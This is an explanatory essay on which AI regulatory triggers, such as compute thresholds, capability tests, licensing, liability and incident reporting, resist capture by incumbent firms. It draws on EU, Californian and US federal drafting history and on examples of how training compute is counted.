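# Which AI regulatory triggers resist being shaped by incumbent firms

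## What is a regulatory trigger, and what does it mean for firms to capture one?

A regulatory trigger is a fact or event that brings a legal duty into force for a firm or product. In tax law it may be an income above a certain sum, in food safety a case of poisoning, and in medicine a company's wish to sell a new drug. The debate over artificial intelligence (AI) law has produced five main candidates: the computing power used to train a model, the result of a test of the model's abilities, the need for a licence, harm the model causes, and an incident the developer must report. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union, several US states and the US Congress have based laws and bills on one or more of these triggers. Most of these laws and bills concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day.

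Firms help to write such rules even though the rules bind them. This is hard to avoid in AI, because a small number of companies own the computers, employ many of the specialists and keep the records that show whether a duty applies. The largest of them are incumbents, firms already established in the market that a rule would govern. If an incumbent can settle the wording of a trigger, or run the test behind it, the law may end up covering only what suits that firm. Triggers probably differ a good deal in how easily incumbents can shape them, which is a reason to prefer some over others, apart from how well each tracks danger.

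### One model, five triggers

A hypothetical company with annual revenue of $400 million trains a language model using 6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. It sells access to the model in Europe and the United States. Six months later, an intruder uses the model to break into a water utility and stop the pumps for two days. Nobody dies, but the utility loses $40 million.

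A **compute threshold** is a number of training operations above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. It applies early, because a developer can calculate the total from the training plan before the run begins. The EU AI Act sets the threshold for its heaviest duties on general-purpose models (evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity) at 10²⁵ operations, so the imagined company owes all of them in Europe. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The same model brings no duties under those two laws. Both states also use a size test, a condition based on a firm's revenue or spending, and set it at $500 million a year, which this company does not reach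 either.

A **capability evaluation** tests what a model can do, especially anything dangerous. It usually takes place between training and release, though developers can test unfinished versions too. Suppose a law imposes duties on companies whose models can break into a defended computer network without human help. A company gives its model one attempt at each of ten practice networks, and the model fails every time. With hacking tools and fifty attempts at each network, it gets into three. Whether the duties apply then depends on how much effort the company, which runs the test, puts into bringing out the model's full ability. This effort is called elicitation.

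**Licensing** forbids training or releasing a model until a public authority has approved it. OpenAI openly argued for licences for powerful models in 2023, but none of the statutes discussed below created such a system, and the imagined company needed nobody's permission. A licensing law would also have to define who must apply, most obviously by a compute threshold or a test result, so it can have the same weaknesses as those triggers.

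**Liability** is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, usually decided by a court after the harm occurs. In the example, the court becomes involved only after the pumps stop and the utility sues. It then considers whether the company was careless and whether that carelessness caused the loss. Under ordinary negligence law, the case does not depend on how many operations the training took. The company may well be more careful before release because it might have to pay, but no official has to check. A legislature can weaken this trigger with a safe harbour, a provision that shields a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions.

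**Incident reporting** requires a developer to tell an authority about certain events within a fixed time. The requirement applies after an event has happened, though the event may be a near miss that hurt nobody. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how signatories will comply with the AI Act, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, which presumably includes a stopped water supply. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, but only developers above its compute threshold have to report. The imagined company must therefore report the stopped water supply to the EU authorities but not to California's.

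A firm can try to change how a trigger affects it by influencing the trigger's definition, measurement, exemptions or later revision. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes industry lobbying to change a definition in the EU AI Act by raising its compute threshold, and to widen an exemption for open-source models, which anyone may download and modify. Measurement mattered in the hacking test, where the result depended on the number of attempts.

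Revision concerns who may change a trigger once it is law. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can decide on its own to apply the heaviest duties to a model below 10²⁵ operations. A draft of California's SB 53 would have had the state's attorney general report the danger from smaller developers to the legislature, but any change would have required a new statute. CSIS notes that even that provision was dropped from the bill.

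### Two ideas of capture

Economists say regulatory capture occurs when rules are turned to private use. The idea owes most to George Stigler of the University of Chicago, whose article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. An industry may want subsidies, fixed prices, restrictions on substitute products or barriers against new rivals, and it can offer votes and campaign money in return. Stigler concluded that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026).

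An industry can win such a contest against a far larger public. The usual explanation, which Dickinson takes from the economist Mancur Olson, is that the gains go to a few firms while the costs are spread across many people. Suppose a clause saves one developer $50 million and costs each of 300 million people 20 cents. The public loses $60 million, more than the developer gains, but the developer can afford a team of lobbyists, while no citizen will travel to a hearing over 20 cents.

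On Stigler's account, the main danger in AI is a strict rule, because a large developer might welcome a costly licence or audit that a start-up cannot afford. Ernesto Dal Bó's later review *Regulatory Capture* (2006) distinguished a narrow sense of capture, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies meant to control them, from a broad one, in which special interests affect any kind of state intervention. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, drew attention to "corrosive capture", in which firms weaken a rule until it falls short of what the public interest requires.

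Capture of Stigler's kind should produce a low threshold or a test too expensive for small firms, whereas corrosive capture should produce a high threshold, a generous exemption or a repeatedly delayed start date. Someone who looks only for barriers to entry will take a weak rule as a sign that industry did not influence it. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 worried about rules that were too weak, or about having no rules. Only three discussed firms using AI policy against their competitors, and one of those doubted that barriers to entry matter much when a training run costs a billion dollars.

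That doubt is strong for firms at the very top of the market, but weaker for a developer that builds on another firm's model or trains cheaply. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent $6 million on its R1 model, though CSIS notes that the total cost of developing it seems to have been much higher. A firm of that size could still decide whether to enter the market based on the cost of an audit.

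### When influence is not capture

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad rules that legislatures write without industry influence. It also excludes cases where a company persuades a legislature to adopt a better rule, whatever the company's motives.

Suppose a developer persuades lawmakers to raise a compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. The change probably helps if the models between the two thresholds are harmless and the regulator has staff for only a dozen cases a year. But if one of those models can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the developer has captured the rule. The lobbyist's letters could be identical in both cases, so they aren't enough to show whether the rule was captured.

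The definition therefore depends on a judgement about the public interest, and people disagree about that. The experts in the interviews named 14 different goals for AI regulation between them. This makes it hard to rank triggers by how often firms capture them. It is easier to observe how much the regulated firms could change a trigger, and whether anyone else could check or undo the change. A trigger that firms can easily shape is exposed to capture, but they may not have captured it.

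Shutting companies out of the drafting process would not help, because officials need their technical knowledge. An official who drafts a compute threshold has to know how engineers count operations and whether they include failed runs. Someone drafting a reporting duty has to know what a serious failure looks like from inside a developer. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as both inevitable and desirable, particularly in a field as technical as AI. But the people who have this knowledge also tend to have an interest in what the rules say. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange had sent former senior officials with experience of fighting cybercrime. Their useful information came "mixed in with things that fit the company's goals".

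Firms can also influence policy in ways other than lobbying meetings. Wei and colleagues list advocacy, donations, the movement of staff between government and industry, control over information, and the deference that officials may feel towards successful executives. Companies can also reach policymakers indirectly, through the academics they fund, the press or private standards bodies. For triggers, control over information may matter most, because a developer that alone knows how much compute a model took, or how it did in its tests, can affect a measurement without speaking to an official.

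### Capture as a lobbying argument

"Capture" is a damaging accusation, and companies use it against rules they dislike. They usually argue that regulation is suspect because the big laboratories want it to keep out small competitors. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations, which seem to serve the accuser. Their examples include statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and by Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Meta and Hugging Face both had business reasons to resist rules on open models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that such rules might burden.

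The accusation could still be true, just as OpenAI's case for licensing could be right despite its commercial interest. But the same evidence should be required whoever is speaking, namely that a rule changed, that a firm worked for the change, and that the public is worse off for it. A company's support for or opposition to regulation doesn't meet any of those conditions by itself.

Academic critics of regulation use capture theory too. Dickinson argues that large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that lawmakers should mostly leave new technology to the general law of harm, contract and crime, which courts develop case by case. This is an argument for liability over the other four triggers, and it holds only if incumbents find courts harder to shape than legislatures. But if companies mainly want less regulation, the absence of a statute may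 itself be a result of their lobbying.

### Firms want different things

Incumbents lobby for different things, and other firms lobby too. While OpenAI was asking for licensing, trade associations generally opposed any rules on general-purpose AI, according to Wei and colleagues. Many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Mistral was a French start-up, hardly an incumbent, when the EU negotiated its AI Act. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former senior French official, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not.

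Some positions are hard to classify. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a proposed transparency framework for legislators that would apply only to the largest developers, presumably including Anthropic. Such a rule would spare start-ups and might well make the public safer. It could also require little change from Anthropic, because the leading developers already follow many of the practices that these frameworks require. The former staffer in the interviews suspected large companies of wanting to turn their existing practice into law so that competitors have to match it. The economist Bruce Yandle called such coalitions "bootleggers and Baptists", because bootleggers profited from bans on Sunday liquor sales while Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and a rule with both kinds of supporter can still be a good one.

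### The laws and bills

The oldest of the US instruments, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reporting to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it still has influence because most of the state bills that followed the order used its threshold as their reference point. CSIS's comparison gives the wrong start date for California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, not in January 2027.

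Congress has passed no equivalent. Six House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its duties would vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists a referral to two House committees and no later action. A month after the bill's introduction, one sponsor was still pressing for a September committee session on it (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

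Other bills fared little better. No AI bill that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to the headline of *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and it is still unclear what they will do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that have not become law when the old Congress ends will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

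The White House has meanwhile relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to their models before release, and on 29 September leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. The exception came on 12 June, when the government used export controls to block foreign citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Both models were available again by 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*.

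| Instrument | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Signed October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Enacted June 2024 | In force; duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Law; takes effect January 2027 |
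| Illinois SB 315 | First half of 2026 | Approved, according to CSIS's June 2026 review |
| FRONTIER Act (US House bill) | Introduced July 2026 | Not enacted |
| US executive actions of 2026 | June to September 2026 | Access order and accord voluntary; the two models under export controls returned by 1 July |

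## How can one tell whether firms have shaped a trigger?

Most of these laws went through several drafts before they passed, and lobbyists often leave behind letters, position papers or meeting records. An investigator can compare successive drafts to find where a trigger changed, then check each change against what firms had asked for. Where the two match, the investigator should look for other explanations, such as pressure from a foreign government or a flaw in the earlier wording. The final step is to ask whether the change left the public worse off, since only a change that did so meets the definition of capture.

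Parliamentary papers make it fairly easy to trace changes to a trigger's wording. In a draft report on the AI Act from April 2022, the European Parliament printed the European Commission's wording in one column and its own amendments in another, sometimes with a reason underneath. One amendment cut the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and the stated reason was to match the EU's data protection law. An investigator can check a stated reason, though it may not be the real one.

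In the EU, Parliament and the Council (which represents the member states' governments) amend the Commission's proposal separately, then negotiate with each other. A clause can therefore appear in a Council draft and be missing from Parliament's text without anyone having removed it. To identify removals, a researcher has to compare each institution's text with its own earlier drafts.

### OpenAI's white paper of 2022

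The Commission's 2021 proposal placed its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, and an annex listed uses that counted, such as screening job applicants. Customers could use a general-purpose system like GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, for almost anything, so lawmakers had to decide whether such a system was high-risk merely because someone might put it to a high-risk use.

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, the employees worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. That September, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI argued, while accepting that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. Perrigo (2023) made the white paper public in the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied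 the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, after freedom of information requests.

One amendment OpenAI opposed, in Parliament's April 2022 draft, would have made a system high-risk if its text could falsely appear to be a person's work. Rosenauer's *The Draft Report for the Artificial Intelligence Act* gives novels and news articles as examples of the text it covered. OpenAI objected that the amendment could make GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E inherently high-risk. It recommended relying instead on another article of the Act, which required companies to disclose that content was artificial.

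The text Parliament approved on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, no longer contained the amendment. Perrigo found that Parliament had also left out earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. It wrote a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", meaning powerful models trained on large quantities of data, and OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this category. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, read the white paper for TIME and concluded, "They got what they asked for."

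This text was Parliament's negotiating position, although Perrigo calls it the final text of the law. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an official summary of the vote, records that members sent the matter back to committee for talks with the other institutions. Those talks produced the final agreement in December 2023. OpenAI's requests therefore matched one institution's position halfway through the process.

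OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked for its input. A spokesperson told TIME that the company had described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely, and had commented on the draft based on that experience. The spokesperson added that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then and that OpenAI supported the EU's goal of safe AI. OpenAI didn't dispute what it had requested in the white paper, or say whether the paper made any difference, which it may not know.

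### What else could explain the match

The match shows that OpenAI wanted these changes and told officials so before Parliament voted. This is decent evidence that OpenAI tried to influence the law, but weaker evidence that it succeeded.

Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, rather than on those that build general-purpose systems. Industry lobbying could therefore have caused the change even if OpenAI's paper had no effect. The US government held a similar view. In October 2022 it warned that requiring every general-purpose provider to meet the Act's risk-management duties would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). American officials may have been repeating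 what American companies had told them, but showing that would require separate evidence.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, between the white paper and the vote. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that its popularity surprised EU legislators. Parliament might well have rewritten its approach to such systems regardless of what any company had sent the year before.

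The new approach also burdened OpenAI. The legal blog Inside Privacy called the duties on foundation models perhaps the most significant change from the Commission's and Council's drafts. Parliament's text would have made companies with systems like ChatGPT disclose AI-generated content, guard against illegal output and publish summaries of the copyrighted material in their training data. It also expanded the high-risk list to include systems for influencing elections and the recommender systems of major social media platforms.

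Dates can weaken an apparent match between what a firm requested and what a law says. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told TIME that after OpenAI's paper the Act gained an exemption for systems that merely aid human decisions, which "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a draft dated 19 October, changes a similar provision about outputs that are "purely accessory" to a decision, but that provision was already in the previous draft, which member states discussed on 22 September. If this is the exemption Leufer meant, OpenAI had at most three weeks to bring it about through its white paper. According to the Council's note, the October changes came from member states' comments. Companies lobby those governments too, so this doesn't rule out their influence.

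Some matches are much better evidence than others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Parliament had a 60% chance of dropping the amendment if OpenAI's paper had no effect, and a 90% chance if the paper was persuasive. Someone who began with even odds on whether it was persuasive should be only 60% sure after seeing the amendment dropped (0.9 ÷ 1.5). Now suppose Parliament had instead copied an unusual sentence from the paper, and that the chance of this was 2% by coincidence and 40% if the paper was persuasive. The same person should then be about 95% sure (0.40 ÷ 0.42). A match is weaker evidence, closer to the first case, when many others made the same request or when the request fixed an obvious flaw.

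It also helps to compare the text with the demands of groups that have other interests. In a joint statement published by AlgorithmWatch, a coalition of civil society organisations compared the April 2022 draft with nine recommendations that 123 organisations had signed. If a text meets many of the demands of both campaigners and companies, a match with either is weaker evidence that they shaped it.

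Researchers who study US federal agencies disagree about how much written comments influence final rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which businesses had disproportionate influence, as well as large computational studies that found, at best, weak links between what commenters requested and what the rules contained. An agency's citation of a comment is also weak evidence that the comment changed the rule. In one study the paper cites, which covered 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

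Whether the public lost is a separate question, and the answer depends on the request. The amendment on human-seeming text would have put a chatbot's birthday poem in the same category as software that rejects job applicants. Dropping it probably did the public little harm, provided that the disclosure duty survived. The removal of general-purpose systems from the high-risk category is harder to judge, because its effect depends on whether the lighter duties were enough for the models that followed GPT-3. Leufer complained that OpenAI advertised its safety measures to politicians but resisted making them a legal minimum. On this record, industry as a whole seems likely to have had some influence, but neither the white paper's own effect nor capture has been proven.

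### Two studies of industry influence

Two studies have tried to describe industry influence on AI policy more broadly. In one, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts in early 2024. In each interview, they presented their list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss and which solutions they consider, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10, and control over information in 9. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though many worried about how much influence industry had.

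These are counts of expert opinion. The sample was not random, and the researchers contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so they did not hear from the people who did the lobbying. The interviews also predate the state laws and federal bills of 2025 and 2026. Wei and colleagues do cite figures showing that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, and accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held that year. These figures measure access to policymakers, but not what changed afterwards.

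Comparing drafts can miss agenda-setting, a prominent form of influence. If a company persuades officials never to consider a licence, no draft will contain a licensing clause, so there will be no deletion to find. One interviewee thought that the period before a proposal exists might be the most important. Earlier documents can provide some of the missing evidence. If a company publishes a voluntary safety policy and a bill later has the same structure, an investigator can compare the bill's first draft with that policy.

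In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture, including lobbying, political contributions and the hyping of technology, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Seventy-five were Reuters stories published around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection the researchers had shared in a private forum. The team found 249 cases of these patterns. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion or strained interpretation of existing laws, such as privacy and copyright law.

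The total of 249 cases depends heavily on which articles Birhane and colleagues read and how they labelled them. They found lobbying in 40% of the articles from their own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. Two people labelled each article independently. At first they chose exactly the same patterns for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they say their results cannot show whether these tactics affected regulation. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, most of the 249 cases would be possible means of capture rather than instances of it.

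Companies' public comments to regulators are a third source of evidence. Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 comments on 40 US government consultations and proposed rules about AI. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than comments of equal length from universities, governments and civil society groups. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material through public comments alone, though the analysis doesn't cover private meetings.

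None of this research compares triggers, so it cannot show, for instance, whether companies find it easier to shape a compute threshold or a reporting duty. That comparison requires looking at how each trigger works and at its drafting history.

### Four points of influence

OpenAI's white paper contained requests at all four of the points where a company can influence a trigger.

| Point of influence | What a company may try to change | What OpenAI asked for in 2022 |
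|---|---|---|
| Definition | Which facts bring the duty into force | Removal of the amendment on text that appears human |
| Measurement | How someone establishes those facts, and who does it | An exemption for providers that assess misuse themselves and take reasonable steps against it |
| Exemptions | Who escapes a duty that would otherwise apply | No new official assessment after a safety update |
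| Later revision | Who can alter the trigger once it is law | A quick way to add uses to the high-risk list, and a power for the Commission to delete them |

Four questions help show how exposed a trigger is to firms' influence: who holds the information, how much judgement the rule leaves, who may change it, and whether an outsider can check it. For example, a Council draft exempted providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had "sufficient reasons" to think customers might misuse the system. OpenAI pointed out that this rewarded companies for not looking for misuse. It proposed that a provider should keep the exemption if it periodically assessed the risk of misuse and took "reasonable mitigation measures".

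The objection was a good one, but the replacement would have relied heavily on the provider. The provider would hold the information about misuse, because it sees how customers use its system. It would also be the first to judge what was "reasonable", a word that leaves plenty of room for interpretation. OpenAI's wording did not require anyone outside the company to check the assessments. An exemption in the body of the Act would normally need new legislation to amend, so a regulator that found it too generous might have to wait years for a change.

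The answers have to be read together. It matters less that a company holds the information if an inspector can demand the records and repeat the measurement. Leaving less room for judgement does not always help, because a company can plan around a fixed number more easily than around a broad standard. A power to revise a trigger quickly helps the public if the regulator uses it to keep up with the technology, but it also gives companies a chance to lobby for changes after the law has passed. OpenAI asked for quick revision both to add new high-risk uses and to remove those that had proved safe.

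A trigger resists influence at a given point if companies cannot change the result on their own, or if someone else can notice the change and undo it. A trigger that resists influence at one point can still be shaped at another. For example, measuring training compute carefully will not bring a developer under the rule if it has already won an exemption.

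## Can firms bend a compute threshold?

A large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so a developer would struggle to hide one. Firms can more easily influence which operations the law counts and where it sets the threshold. They can also benefit if nobody moves the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

### How to count a training run

For most language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these "active" parameters count in the calculation.

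A model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but less than a fifth of the 10²⁶ used in California.

Someone who doesn't know the model's design can estimate its training compute from the hardware instead. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they averaged 40% of full speed, 20,000 of them would need about 12 weeks to train the model above.

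Heim and Koessler consider training compute the best measure available for deciding which models deserve a regulator's attention. The figure is known early and easy to estimate, and a company that rents out the chips can confirm it without learning the developer's secrets. Training with more compute also costs more, so a threshold tends to spare small developers.

Heim and Koessler also argue that a developer who evades the threshold by training with less compute will normally end up with a weaker model. To get the example model under 10²⁵, its developer would have to stop at about 8.3 trillion tokens, a little over half the planned data. Leaving that weaker model unregulated would matter less. They still regard compute as a crude guide to danger, and would use it only as a first filter, with closer tests afterwards to decide what precautions a model needs.

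Outsiders have a harder time checking a developer's compute use when the developer keeps the records to itself. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Days earlier, David Sacks, a former White House adviser, had associated leading models with about 10²⁷ operations while objecting to a proposed 10²⁵ threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

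Independent analysts also had trouble. One commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread about Kaplan's figures, had guessed that an earlier generation of Claude Opus models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now thought his assumptions about the chips' efficiency and numerical precision had been wrong. Such an error is enough to put a model on the wrong side of California's threshold. A regulator therefore needs the power to demand training records, or it will have to accept the developer's figure.

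### What goes into the total

Developers train a language model in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to improve skills such as reasoning and programming. A law that sets a compute threshold has to specify which of these stages count toward it.

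Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute toward a threshold. They argue that the research linking compute to performance was based on pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute, or about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Many companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so if fine-tuning counted, a regulator would need a new calculation each time.

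This argument is weaker now, because it assumed that the later stages used little compute. Pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, but developers now rely heavily on other methods that can use a lot of compute. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10²⁴ operations on pre-training, 1.5 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning and 10²⁴ on generating artificial training data. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, just over the EU threshold, but a rule that counted only pre-training would not cover the model.

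The EU uses the broader count, which Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, says includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 take the same approach and allow a 30% error margin in a developer's estimate. A company that reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵ without breaking the guidelines. California's SB 53 also requires developers to add the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to that of the original run.

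President Biden's Executive Order 14110 left unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) proposed that the United States count fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they found a statistically significant gain in performance at about that level. Their rule would spare companies from counting minor adjustments, but it would also create a second threshold that companies could stay under. A developer could pre-train with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tune with another 14%, for a total of 1.08 × 10²⁶, and still be under the 10²⁶ threshold because the fine-tuning would not count.

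Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model normally takes on a provider's duties if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations. Few companies that adapt models use nearly that much compute. The rule probably suits small firms, but it also lets someone remove a model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning without becoming its provider.

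### Capability that a count misses

Some techniques improve a model without adding much to its compute total. In knowledge distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter per token, so a teacher with 200 billion active parameters can produce a trillion tokens of training text with 4 × 10²³ operations. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on eight trillion tokens, made up of that text and other data, takes another 2.4 × 10²⁴.

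The total is 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the EU threshold even with the synthetic data included. It excludes the compute used to train the teacher, although the student benefits from that training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, and recommend that regulators take this into account. With the full tenfold adjustment, the student would count as 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations and the heaviest EU duties would apply.

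They propose something similar for model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again. They estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute, so a model that took 8 × 10²⁴ operations in total might be equivalent to one trained from scratch with between 10²⁵ and 3.3 × 10²⁵.

These adjustments would make the threshold follow capability more closely, but they would also give up much of what made compute attractive. Anyone with the records can add up operations, but choosing between a saving of 20% and one of 76% takes judgement, and the developer knows best how much it gained from the older model. If the rule allowed an adjustment of "up to" tenfold, companies would probably argue mostly about how large it should be.

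The May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 went further in this direction. It covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well, on common benchmarks, as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This rule would have kept covering equally capable models as training became more efficient, without amendment. It would also have required developers to predict their own models' performance and choose the tests for the comparison. The final bill used a count of operations together with a minimum training cost.

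Inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it, is even harder to include in a compute threshold. Users can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a problem repeatedly and keep the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that raising inference compute 100 to 1,000 times beyond the usual optimum can make up for about 100 times less training. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that AI agents' measured abilities change when testers let them use more computing power.

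Ansari (2026) surveyed threshold regimes in *Beyond Training* and found that none places any duty on inference. Ansari considers the framework that Erben and colleagues wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre the most detailed technical defence of the EU threshold, and it covers only training. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators consider inference too, but a developer can't know before release how much compute its customers will use. A threshold that included inference would therefore lose the advantage of applying early.

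Pistillo and Villalobos call these techniques potential loopholes. They describe how a company could use them to avoid the law, not cases where one did. It is difficult to tell from outside why a company used a technique. Distillation, for example, makes a model cheaper to run, which is reason enough to use it regardless of the law. Heim and Koessler describe gradual efficiency gains as ordinary technical progress, not circumvention. They may be right about the motive, but a company escapes the duties either way if its capable model falls below the threshold.

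### The European bargain of 2023

The European Parliament's position of June 2023 placed duties on every foundation model, however much compute was used to train it. By October, EU negotiators were moving towards tiers, with heavier duties for the most capable models. The French, German and Italian governments then resisted binding rules on the models themselves. In a joint paper that November, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", initially without penalties, and wanted the law to focus on how people use AI.

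Two European start-ups had been lobbying for much the same thing. Cédric O made Mistral's case in Paris, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in public that the Act should regulate applications rather than the underlying models. Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg developer, pressed the German government. The company had just announced a funding round of about $500 million, with large German companies among the investors.

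The institutions reached a deal on 8 December. All providers of general-purpose models would owe some basic duties, such as documentation and a summary of their training data, with partial relief for open-source models. Heavier duties would apply to models with "systemic risk", which would be presumed for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Parliament kept binding rules for all general-purpose models, while the three governments got a law whose heavier duties would not apply to their national champions for now.

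The Commission thought at the time that the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Mistral's and Aleph Alpha's models were below it. The heaviest duties therefore fell on the largest American developers and not on their European challengers, which would be a poor result for the American firms if they had designed the bargain to keep out competitors.

The evidence that start-ups influenced the outcome is fairly strong. They asked for relief, their own governments took up the cause although this did them some political harm, and the final text gave the start-ups part of what they wanted. But the French and German governments had their own reasons to protect young companies that might reduce Europe's dependence on American technology, and they might have done so without much prompting. The start-ups also didn't get their main request, which was to keep the models free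 of binding duties altogether.

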